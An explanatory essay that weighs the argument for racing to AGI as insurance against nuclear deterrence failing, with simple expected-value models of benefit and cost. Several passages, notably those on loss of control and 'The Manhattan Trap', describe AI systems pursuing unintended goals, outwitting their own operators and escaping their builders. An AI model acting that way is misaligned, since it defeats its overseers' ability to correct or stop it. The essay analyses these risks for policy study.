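# Racing to AGI as insurance against the failure of nuclear deterrence

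## Nuclear retaliation, AGI and the dispute over racing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Several American companies and some developers abroad openly aim to build it, and some politicians and executives argue that the United States must do so before China does. One reason they give is that the first country with AGI could dominate all the others. A common reply is that both countries have nuclear weapons, so the loser of the race could still destroy the winner's cities, and the winner would have to treat it with care.

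The insurance argument answers that reply. Nobody can be sure that nuclear forces would stay secure against a rival with AGI, and a country whose forces failed might never recover its independence. On this view, even a small chance that nuclear deterrence would fail justifies racing, much as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

### Why retaliation deters

Deterring a state means persuading it not to act by making the likely harm to it exceed the gains. Nuclear weapons do this unusually well, partly because they are so destructive and partly because a state can use them on an enemy's population without first defeating the enemy's army. The strategist Thomas Schelling made this second point in 1966, and the political scientist James Fearon returns to it in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.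 In earlier wars, a country that had lost on the battlefield had mostly lost its means of hurting the victor, but a nuclear power can still use its weapons when it is losing.

A state can retaliate after a nuclear attack only if some of its nuclear weapons and the links used to command them survive. The weapons and links that could survive make up its second-strike force, which governments go to great lengths to protect. The United States divides its weapons between missiles in hardened silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that crews drive between hiding places. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes career advice and research on AI risk, the former White House technology official Nikita Lalwani called the secure second strike the cornerstone of deterrence. She said that striking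 first would be suicidal as long as each side has one.

A little algebra makes the attacker's problem clearer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper on the AGI race, includes a simple model of a nuclear standoff for comparison. Let π be the probability that a first strike succeeds, V the value of winning, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the fixed cost of making the attempt. Attacking pays only if

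πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0, which is the same as V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If we leave out I for simplicity, an attack with an even chance of success makes sense only if the prize is worth more than everything that retaliation would destroy. At 90 per cent, the prize has to be worth more than a ninth of that, and at 99 per cent, more than a ninety-ninth. When D stands for several of the attacker's own largest cities, few prizes justify an attack until success is close to certain. The attacker also has to trust its estimate of π, even though it can never rehearse the operation against the real target.

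A disarming first strike, which strategists call a "splendid first strike", destroys or disables all of a rival's nuclear forces so that it cannot retaliate. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed even one might suffer more than the strike was worth. Damage limitation means destroying enough of the rival's forces to reduce retaliation without preventing it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who gave the 80,000 Hours interview together with Lalwani, described a long dispute over the value of damage limitation. Most academic specialists think that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the devastation would make talk of victory meaningless. American policy has nonetheless long favoured damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

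### How a weak state resists a strong one

North Korea is the standard example of what a small nuclear force can do. Its population is less than half of South Korea's and about 7 per cent of the United States'. Winter-Levy put their combined economic advantage over it at a thousandfold. Before 1945, a state so outmatched would have needed a great-power ally to hold off a determined enemy, and Fearon argues that North Korea no longer needs one. American superiority in warheads, tanks and soldiers does not make an invasion any safer if some North Korean nuclear weapons would survive the opening attack. That superiority also has not given Washington enough leverage to make the Kim family stop building them.

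It is hard to say how much of North Korea's safety comes from nuclear weapons. Seoul is dangerously exposed to a barrage of conventional missiles from the North, as Fearon himself notes, and the regime had lasted for more than half a century before its first nuclear test in 2006. The case is stronger as evidence about coercion, because the nuclear-armed government has not given in on the matters it cares about most, despite its opponents' enormous advantage in wealth and arms.

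Fearon explains this by comparing past wars between great powers to a wrestling match, which the larger and more skilful side could expect to win. An intense crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome, and a leadership fighting for its survival will usually care more than a foreign government that would like it gone. Winter-Levy similarly said that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet there are firm limits to what Washington can extract from Moscow on issues that Moscow considers vital.

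Nuclear deterrence offers much less protection on lesser issues, because a threat of nuclear war is believable only when the stakes are extreme. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and they doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. They expect that if the United States lost a race to AGI while deterrence held, it could no longer police the globe but could still defend its own territory.

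### Three ways to defeat a second-strike force

An attacker could try to destroy the weapons themselves. It would have to locate every submarine and mobile launcher, then hit them and the silos almost simultaneously. Speed matters because many nuclear states have a policy of launching on warning. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) explains that these states would fire on the evidence of their sensors, before any warhead had landed.

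Another way to prevent retaliation is to disable the command and communications network of satellites, radars, bunkers and radio links through which a government learns of an attack, decides what to do and sends orders to its forces. The American network consists of more than 150 systems. If it failed at the right moment, the order to use the weapons might never arrive, even if the weapons survived. Fearon expects such a failure to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications came back.

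Finally, an attacker could let the other side launch its missiles and then intercept them. A land-based missile takes half an hour or less to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, a missile defence has to detect the launch, work out where perhaps hundreds of missiles are heading, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads.

An attacker could combine these methods. Pimpale notes that the better an attacker's missile defence is, the less thorough its first strike needs to be, and Winter-Levy suggested that a cyberattack on command systems might give the attacker time to hunt for submarines and launchers. Specialists disagree about whether AGI would make any of this feasible. Pimpale thinks a large lead in AI could, but Fearon thinks it unlikely.

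### AGI, superintelligence and racing

Definitions of AGI differ in the level of performance they require. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires performance on most cognitive tasks to match that of the most competent humans. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. These differences help explain why forecasts vary so widely. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall et al. report that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived.

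Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Rendall and his co-authors suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Fears for nuclear deterrence mostly concern superintelligence, but AGI matters because it could do AI research. Each generation of systems might then help to build a better one, in a feedback loop that researchers call an intelligence explosion. If the loop is strong, superintelligence could follow AGI quickly, and a lead of a few months could widen into one that no rival could close. It is unclear whether the loop would be that strong, but the possibility is why so many people treat AGI as the finishing line.

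A state is racing when the aim of reaching AGI before a rival governs its decisions about AI development and makes it less cautious. Heavy spending on AI alone does not count as racing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write that a state that decides to race has two priorities, avoiding any rule or self-restraint that might slow its own work and trying to slow its competitor's. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence.

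The prize in such a race is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its holder's will on every rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), set the threshold at the ability to achieve "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder can sustain its position indefinitely. Ordinary military superiority would not be enough to dominate a nuclear-armed state. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses "subnuclear dominance" for the power to subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stays intact, and "strategic monopoly" for an advantage that overturns the nuclear balance as well. Only a strategic monopoly would be decisive against a country such as Russia or China.

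None of this helps a winner that cannot control the AI it has built. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and people cannot correct or stop them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes two schools of thought that disagree about this risk. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" expect the builders of superintelligence to keep it under control and use it to overpower everyone else. Those of the "extinction doctrine" expect similarly rapid progress but think humanity will probably lose control, with extinction or permanent disempowerment as the likely result. A race could also provoke a preventive attack, in which a state uses sabotage or military force now to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage.

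### The dispute in three steps

The dispute over racing and nuclear weapons can now be set out as a proposal, an objection and an answer to the objection.

1. Race to AGI, because the winner could dominate every rival.
2. That is no reason to race, because a nuclear-armed loser could still retaliate, and so the winner could not dominate it.
3. Race anyway, because step 2 might be false, and the loss would then be irreversible.

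*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contains the simplest version of step 1. In its model, the country that comes second has no credible second strike and ends up with a payoff of roughly zero. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the same claim about the real world in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he wrote that the winner's military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

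People who take step 2 can grant that AGI would make its owner far richer, and stronger in conventional war. But they deny that these gains would let the owner dominate a country that can still destroy the owner's cities. Goldstein and Salib claim only that, if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not "rule the world". Fearon is more confident that deterrence will hold, and he concludes that fear of a rival getting AGI first does not warrant costly or dangerous policies.

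Step 3 is the insurance argument, the subject of everything that follows. It requires a much weaker claim than step 1. Aschenbrenner has to be right that superintelligence would defeat nuclear forces. Someone at step 3 only has to think that nobody can rule this out, and can consistently believe that deterrence will probably survive. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reasons this way in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He concedes that the nuclear deterrent may still be effective against a country with powerful AI, "but it seems too high stakes to take a risk".

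Evidence that a disarming first strike would be very hard therefore weakens step 3 without refuting it. It lowers the estimated chance of disaster, and a defender of the argument can reply that even a low chance of permanent subjection is worth making sacrifices to avoid. A country that falls behind in an ordinary arms race can hope to catch up later, but it might never get the opportunity under a rival with a decisive strategic advantage.

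People who are equally unsure whether nuclear deterrence would hold can still disagree about racing, because racing has its own dangers, including loss of control and war, which could also be irreversible. Lalwani and Winter-Levy want governments to take seriously the possibility that AI will advance faster than nuclear states can adapt, even if it is unlikely. They recommend searching nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, and they also advise caution in public statements about the need to race.

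## The case for racing as insurance

Amodei makes his version of the insurance argument in only a few paragraphs of *The Adolescence of Technology*, in a section on how governments and companies might misuse AI to seize power. The outcome he fears most there is a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship, and he is responding to readers who trust nuclear weapons to prevent it.

The AI he describes is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in January 2026 he thought it might be only one or two years away. This standard is more demanding than AGI. He thinks that if one country's military controlled such a system and other countries had nothing equivalent, a war between them would be like a war between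 humans and mice.

### How the deterrent might fail

Amodei suggests that powerful AI might defeat a nuclear force by finding a way to detect and strike submarines, running influence operations against the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attacking the satellites that detect missile launches. An attack on the satellites could prevent a government from launching its silo-based missiles before the attacker's warheads arrived, but it would not stop submarines from retaliating. Influence operations against crews and officers might keep an intact force from firing. Amodei gives no probability for any of the three and does not explain how an AI would carry them out.

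He then suggests that a country might be able to take over others with AI surveillance and propaganda, without attacking their nuclear weapons or creating a clear moment at which a nuclear response would be appropriate. A nuclear threat works best against an act that both sides can recognise, such as an invasion. If a foreign power slowly gained influence over a country's officials, news and voters, the victim might never see an act worth a nuclear war, and even a perfectly secure second-strike force would not help. He gives this possibility one sentence in the essay. Elsewhere he treats surveillance and propaganda mainly as tools that a government would use on its own people, and it is much less clear how they would give a government control of a suspicious foreign state.

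In one of two important footnotes to the passage, Amodei considers the alternative of making nuclear forces harder to attack. He thinks nuclear-armed democracies should do this, but he would not rely on it, because nobody knows what powerful AI will be able to do or which defences will work against it.

In the other, he grants that the weapons might still work and asks whether anyone would use them. An attacker with a vast swarm of armed drones might bet that the defender wouldn't. The defender's leaders might hesitate to start a nuclear war over drones, which could seem less severe than a nuclear attack even if they could conquer the country. This worry is stronger for allies of nuclear powers than for the nuclear powers themselves. Fearon's comparison with an auction suggests that a government would run a much higher risk of nuclear war to avoid being conquered than to save Taiwan.

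According to the same footnote, countries might disagree about whether the deterrent still works. If one government believed that its AI had neutralised a rival's weapons and the rival believed otherwise, both might stand firm in a crisis, which could lead to nuclear war even if the deterrent still worked.

### From defence to staying ahead

Amodei argues that countermeasures such as better cyberdefence or drones to fight drones are not an alternative to an AI race, because they will only be possible with "comparably powerful AI". A country without it could not match the number or quality of an attacker's drones, and its cyberdefences would fall behind the attacks. He concludes that whether countermeasures are possible depends on the balance of power in AI.

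Taken alone, this is a reason only to keep up. If two countries had comparable systems, each could use its own to protect its command networks and submarines, and neither would need a lead. Amodei's reason for coming first is that whoever first enters the feedback loop of an intelligence explosion might gain a runaway advantage, and he wants to make sure that isn't an authoritarian country. The case for winning therefore depends on how strong the loop is. If it is weak, a country a few months behind would still have comparable AI when it needed it.

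He also wants a lead in AI for more than protection. He writes that a coalition of democracies with "predominance" in powerful AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses, as well as defend itself. Uncertainty about nuclear deterrence does not by itself support this further goal, because a country can insure itself against conquest without trying to become strong enough to restrain everyone else.

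### What Amodei concludes

The policies Amodei draws from this are narrower than a race regardless of the consequences. The most important is to stop selling chips, chip-making tools and datacentres to China. He says China is several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity, and he expects those to be the critical years for building powerful AI. He compares selling China chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

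He would also arm democracies with AI, "carefully and within limits". His company supplies AI to American and allied defence and intelligence agencies, and he gives priority to defending Ukraine and Taiwan. But he rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. He wants great caution over fully autonomous weapons, partly because a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He proposes using AI for national defence in every way except those that would make democracies more like their autocratic adversaries.

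He favours a compromise on speed. He argues that denying China chips would give democracies a buffer of a few years at most, which they could use to build AI more carefully while still going fast enough to beat the autocracies comfortably. He admits that taking time to make AI safe is in real tension with staying ahead. This is racing in the sense that the aim of finishing first governs democracies' decisions by setting a minimum speed. But a government following his advice would use some of its lead for caution, unlike one that put speed above everything.

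Amodei has a commercial interest in much of this. Anthropic builds the systems he wants democracies to have, and limits on China's access to chips also hold back its competitors. He acknowledges that his position is awkward and includes AI companies among the actors that might misuse AI to gain power. His interest is a reason to check his premises, but it does not show that any of them is false.

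### Aschenbrenner's more confident case

Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a bolder argument in 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He thinks superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent in a first strike, and he calls the resulting conflict "no contest".

His main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years fought Iraq's army, the fourth largest in the world. By his figures, the ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks and 292 people while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and 20,000 to 50,000 people. He argues that billions of automated scientists and engineers could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be as decisive as the coalition's. If the intelligence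 explosion is fast, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough.

The Gulf War is good evidence about conventional fighting, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so we cannot infer from its defeat how a second-strike force would fare against the same technological lead. For that, Aschenbrenner relies on a list of future weapons. Better sensors would locate submarines and mobile launchers, while millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip across borders to sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories would turn out thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent, as a small preview of what missile defence could do. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, three would still have got through at that success rate, so future defences would have to be far better than Israel's,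 as he expects them to be.

Aschenbrenner's uncertainty is about China. He allows that the Chinese government might prove incompetent at AI or stifle it with regulation, but "wouldn't count on it". He writes that he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, and that it might even behave responsibly with superintelligence. But he points to its record of repression and concludes that if America and its allies lose, "we risk it all". This too is insurance reasoning, against the possibility that China will try to win and then abuse its victory. He largely takes the defeat of nuclear deterrence for granted.

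He would like democracies to have a lead of about two years, partly so that they could pause for safety work. Once American victory was clear, he would offer China a deal. China would accept limits on dangerous uses of superintelligence in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs.

### Official calls to win

American officials have called for the United States to win the race to AGI without discussing whether the loser's nuclear weapons would still protect it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). It asked Congress to fund leading AI, cloud and datacentre companies through multiyear contracts, and wanted the defence secretary to rate the project "DX", which would give it national priority. Its general reason was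 that a country with a lead in key technologies would "tip the balance of power in its favor". The commission also notes that Chinese military experts expect AI to help them track an adversary's submarines and land-based nuclear forces, but it mentions this only as one use of AI in military intelligence and does not connect it to the recommendation on AGI.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by President Trump, who calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction, which the Center for a New American Security reprinted with comments in *Noteworthy* (2025), likens the contest to the space race and predicts that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. The dominance in these passages is technological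 and commercial, and a country could have it and still be unable to give orders to Russia or China.

These documents express confidence that leadership in AI brings power and do not present racing as a precaution. The idea that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance had spread in Washington before the plan appeared. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says the idea became popular in policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, along with the beliefs that AGI was imminent and would arrive suddenly. Policymakers then settled on slowing China by restricting its access to chips. So people who simply expected the winner to dominate already supported the measure Amodei recommends as a precaution.

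### The four premises

Amodei does not set his argument out in numbered steps, but the case for racing as insurance needs four premises:

1. Nuclear deterrence might fail against a country with a large lead in AI.
2. A country that lost its independence in this way could not recover it.
3. Rivals will go on developing AI whatever that country does.
4. Being ahead in AI makes the disaster less likely.

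All four are necessary. A country that could recover from defeat might sensibly wait, and one whose rivals would stop if it stopped could try to negotiate a halt. If a lead brought no protection, racing would have only downsides.

The best reason to think deterrence might fail is that nobody has ever had to defend a nuclear force against an opponent that can do decades of research in a few years. Confidence that submarines will stay hidden comes from long experience with human adversaries and the sensors they could build. That experience is a weaker guide to an adversary that may find methods no one has thought of. Amodei notes that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale, including in state-sponsored espionage, and he expects powerful AI to be able to compromise almost any computer system. A disarming strike is hard because every part of it has to work, but a defender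 who rules one out still has to consider subversion and the chance that the attacker will call its bluff.

A low chance that nuclear deterrence will fail would not refute the argument, because the size of the loss also matters. Amodei applies the same principle to "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. They might be indigestible to every organism on Earth, and in the worst case they could crowd out all other life. He concedes this might seem unlikely but still wants people to treat it as a first-class risk.

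Supporters of nuclear deterrence cannot easily dismiss a small chance of conquest as unworthy of the defender's attention, because deterrence relies on the idea that even a small chance of retaliation is enough to restrain an attacker.

The comparison also weakens the argument, because a rival that acquired the means to defeat deterrence would still have to trust an untested plan enough to bet its own population on it, or persuade its victim that it did. The probability that deterrence fails is therefore lower than the probability that AGI could defeat a nuclear force, though a rival might trust its plan wrongly, as Amodei's footnote on conflicting assessments suggests.

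The principle also does not favour racing in particular. Amodei recommends safeguards and restraint for mirror life and other biological dangers. He also considers AI with unintended goals a real risk with a measurable probability. A small chance of losing control of AI deserves the same weight as a small chance of losing the deterrent, and whether racing is worth it depends on how the two risks compare.

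**The loss would be permanent.** Dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people have sometimes refused. Amodei argues that AI could remove this limit, since machines would do the work of soldiers, police and informers. Aschenbrenner expects a robotic army and police force to obey one leader perfectly, which would end the threat of coups and popular revolts. Foreign powers have also brought down tyrannies, but none could bring down a government with a decisive strategic advantage.

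This is a strong reason to think that such a regime could last, provided its AI stays obedient, but a weaker reason to think that one would arise. A victor might settle for protecting itself and taking the best of the world's trade, which would be a serious but perhaps temporary defeat for the loser. Part of the danger would also remain after an American victory. Amodei points out that even if several powers had comparable AI and none could conquer the others, each could still use it to repress its own population indefinitely.

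**Rivals will go on regardless.** Amodei argues that if the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", because the recipe for powerful AI is simple, the economic and military rewards are enormous, and no one has a meaningful way to enforce a halt.

Aschenbrenner observes that the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each would keep thousands of weapons, so a side that cheated by building more would still face devastating retaliation. An agreement to halt AI would lack that safety margin if a few months' lead were decisive. A country that cheated in secret could win outright, and each side would have reason to cheat first for fear that the other would. The argument is good if small leads are decisive. If they are not, a cheater would gain less and the other side would have more time to respond.

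Chan (2026) told Congress in *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge* that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". China could still get there through ordinary commercial development, so the premise can hold even if China is not racing now. But a defender of racing has to believe that China would not slow down if the United States did, or speed up if the United States raced.

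Being ahead in AI lowers the risk that a country's nuclear deterrent will fail. The leader can find and repair weaknesses in its own command networks before an enemy discovers them. It can also test whether new sensors would expose its submarines and, if so, change how it operates them. A country that is far behind may not know that its deterrent has stopped working until a rival issues an ultimatum. Staying ahead is the surest way to avoid that position, particularly if a lead in AI compounds over time.

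This premise has to hold after counting the dangers that racing creates, and some of the evidence against it comes from its own supporters. Aschenbrenner warns that the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous" early in superintelligence, because a country about to fall irreversibly behind would want to disable its rival's datacentres while it still could. He also fears that two countries in a close race would each rush through the intelligence explosion without time to make their systems safe. His answer to both problems is a healthy lead, but the United States cannot decide on its own how large its lead will be. If China responds by racing too, the United States may aim for a two-year lead and end up only two months ahead.

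## What the insurance argument has to show

The insurance argument depends on how likely nuclear deterrence is to fail, not just on whether it could, because a one-in-two chance would justify very different sacrifices from a one-in-a-million chance. Writing the argument as a simple sum shows how small the dangers of racing have to be for the argument to work.

### Benefit and cost

Counted only as protection against domination, the benefit of racing is

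benefit = p × r × D

- p is the chance that a large lead in AGI would allow a rival to defeat the country's second-strike force.
- r is the amount by which racing lowers the chance that the rival gets that lead first. If the chance is 30 per cent without racing and 10 per cent with it, r is 0.2.
- D is the loss the country would suffer if the rival dominated it.

The terms multiply because racing gives this protection only if two things are both true: the rival would otherwise have gained the lead, and that lead would have defeated the country's nuclear weapons. D averages over what a dominant rival might do, so it is smaller if the rival might well leave the country alone.

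The cost is

cost = c × C + w × W

Here c is how much racing raises the chance of losing control of AI, and C is the loss if that happens. Likewise, w is how much racing raises the chance of nuclear war, and W is the loss from such a war. Only added risk counts, because a danger that would be just as great without racing is no reason not to race. The sum leaves out money. It also leaves out economic growth and medical advances, which would be reasons to build AGI even if nuclear deterrence were perfectly safe.

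Let p be 0.1 and r be 0.2, values chosen for easy arithmetic and not as estimates. Set every loss to 1, so that domination, lost control and nuclear war are equally bad. The benefit of racing is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.02, a reduction of two percentage points in the risk of catastrophe. Racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than two points of risk from lost control and war combined. If p is 0.5, the limit rises to 10 points. If p is 1, so that a large lead would certainly defeat the country's nuclear forces, the limit is 20 points.

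The justified added risk cannot be higher than that without a larger r or a larger D. Even someone who is certain that nuclear weapons would be useless against AGI can justify only as much added danger as racing removes. If p is one in a hundred, the justified added risk is one in five hundred. A small chance that deterrence fails can therefore justify racing, but only if the dangers that racing adds are even smaller.

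Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival. With r at 0.2 and equal losses, an added risk of 10 percentage points breaks even only if the rival's lead would have a 50% chance of defeating the deterrent. An official who thought the deterrent would probably hold could not defend that gamble as insurance, unless domination was much worse than losing control.

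Many people would rank human extinction as worse than domination by an adversary, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that it may be substantially worse. If losing control of AGI is five times as bad as domination, cutting the risk of domination by two percentage points justifies adding only 0.4 points to the risk of losing control. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a state that cares only about its own survival, for which extinction and being at an enemy's mercy are equally the worst possible outcome. They contrast it with the physicist Arthur Compton. When scientists discussed whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. A government that thinks like that state will accept far more risk than one that thinks like Compton, even if both assign the same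 probabilities.

### When the risks come together

The added risk of losing control is probably higher if AGI can defeat nuclear forces, though we have so far treated it as the same either way. An AI that could outwit the people guarding a foreign arsenal might also outwit its own operators. Rendall and his co-authors compare people speculating about how superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. They think the real question is whether humans would remain in control.

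Suppose that racing adds a 10 per cent chance of lost control in the cases where AI is strong enough to defeat deterrence, and 1 per cent in the cases where it isn't. The cost is then

p × 0.10 + (1 − p) × 0.01

If p is 0.1, this comes to 0.010 + 0.009 = 0.019, against a benefit of 0.020. Racing is still better, but only by a tenth of a percentage point, and an added chance of nuclear war above one in a thousand would cancel the gain.

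The link between the two risks also makes the net gain grow more slowly as p rises. If the cost stayed at 1.9 points, raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 would increase the net gain from 0.1 points to 8.1. With linked risks, the cost rises to 5.5 points and the net gain is 4.5. The argument that superintelligence would overpower every nuclear force therefore supports racing, but it is also a reason to fear building superintelligence.

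The case for racing is stronger under the opposite assumption, that control is at risk only where deterrence fails. This would be true if any AI too weak to defeat a nuclear force were also easy to control. The expected harm is then p × 0.10 and the expected benefit is p × 0.20. The p cancels, so racing does more good than harm whenever r × D is greater than 0.10 × C. Evidence that submarines are hard to find would no longer count against racing, because lowering p reduces the harm and the benefit in the same proportion.

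The table gives both versions in percentage points of catastrophe, with r at 0.2, all losses at 1 and no added risk of war.

| p | Benefit | Cost if racing adds 10% where deterrence fails and 1% where it holds | Cost if racing adds 10% where deterrence fails and nothing where it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

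In the first version, racing breaks even when p is about 9 per cent. In the second, racing is always worthwhile on these numbers, but only because the table leaves out war. A rival decides whether to attack before anyone knows if the lead would defeat its weapons, so the risk of war depends on what the rival fears and remains even when p is low. If racing adds half a percentage point to the risk of nuclear war, it is worthwhile in the second version only when p is above 5 per cent.

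The risks may not be linked in this way. AGI might help engineers design much better sensors for tracking submarines, and a network of sensors operated by people need be no harder to control than the ones navies already have. That would raise p without raising c by much, although the country would still have to trust the AI that helped design the sensors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that some of the dangers may even be inversely related. Learning that AI is unlikely to seize power for itself could make it more likely that people will misuse it, since a government bent on domination needs AI that obeys. If so, a rival would be most dangerous in the cases where racing carried the least risk of losing control of AI.

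### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman's case against racing centres on the link between these risks. They grant their opponents that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. In the formula, that means setting p close to 1. They then argue that anyone who sets p that high must also set the costs higher.

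Racing makes war more likely because, as Aschenbrenner also warned, a rival about to fall behind would be tempted to strike first, perhaps with a limited attack on datacentres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman see three ways a country might race without much risk of provoking an attack. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and there would be no need to beat them. The country might keep its project secret, but the size of the datacentres would make that very hard. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

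Seeking a decisive military advantage through AI makes losing control of the AI both worse and more likely. A system able to overwhelm the world's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its builder if it escaped. A lead is decisive only if rivals cannot match it in time. If AI improved gradually, rivals would see defeat coming and could steal the research, catch up or attack. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect a decisive advantage to come from a sudden leap in ability, probably through an intelligence explosion. Control would be hardest then, because methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on far stronger ones, and researchers would have little time to find others.

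The third danger they describe is to the winner's own democracy. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. This danger reduces the benefit of racing. If H is the loss a country should expect from its own side's victory, the benefit is p × r × (D − H). Setting H at a quarter of D lowers the benefit in the first example from 0.020 to 0.015.

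Racing can still be the better choice, as one example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the United States regards those outcomes as equally bad, it will build because the risk is lower. The last row of the table uses these numbers and shows a net gain of 10 percentage points.

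Katzke and Futerman would answer the argument by lowering the 20 per cent. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint to racing alone and will race only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. If the United States were confident that China was holding back, r would fall towards zero and there would be nothing left to insure against.

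A country can have good reason to hold back without being certain that its rival will too. Suppose each side values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, a mutual race at 1 and holding back alone at 0. A country then does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the chance would have to be more than one in two. A country can therefore accept less reliable inspections when a race is more dangerous.

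Someone who makes the insurance argument can say they claim only that superintelligence might defeat nuclear deterrence, which is a fair answer to the charge that racing is self-defeating. But racing protects a country from domination only in the cases where deterrence fails, and the reasoning of *The Manhattan Trap* applies in those cases. In all the others, the country takes on whatever danger racing adds and gets no protection in return. Whether racing is worth the risk depends on how large that added danger is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

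### Fearon's Calvinball objection

In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon objects to how people arrive at a high p. He compares some arguments about AGI to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go.

Fearon illustrates this with an imaginary exchange. Someone suggests that AGI could break into a country's nuclear command system, and he replies that the country could disconnect the system from outside networks. The other person then suggests that AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run it. Fearon has no remedy for that, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the country's five worst problems if it happened. If AGI could build a perfect missile defence, he says, the country could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory, as criminals smuggle drugs. To the suggestion that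 AGI could detect all the smuggling, he replies, "That would really be something."

Fearon argues that if we assume AGI could have any power that physics allows, we can imagine unlimited threats and have no way to protect against them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all work on AI everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to AGI would make little sense, because nobody could hold a government, even their own, to account if it had such powers.

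Unlimited powers would push p towards 1, but they do not favour racing, because they would also make the AI nearly impossible for anyone to control. Let q be the chance that the winner, whoever it is, loses control of its AI. Coming first then saves a country from domination only when the winner keeps control, so we multiply the benefit by 1 − q. If q is close to 1, the benefit is almost zero. Even a q of 10 per cent lowers the benefit in the earlier example from 0.020 to 0.018, which is below the 0.019 needed to justify racing.

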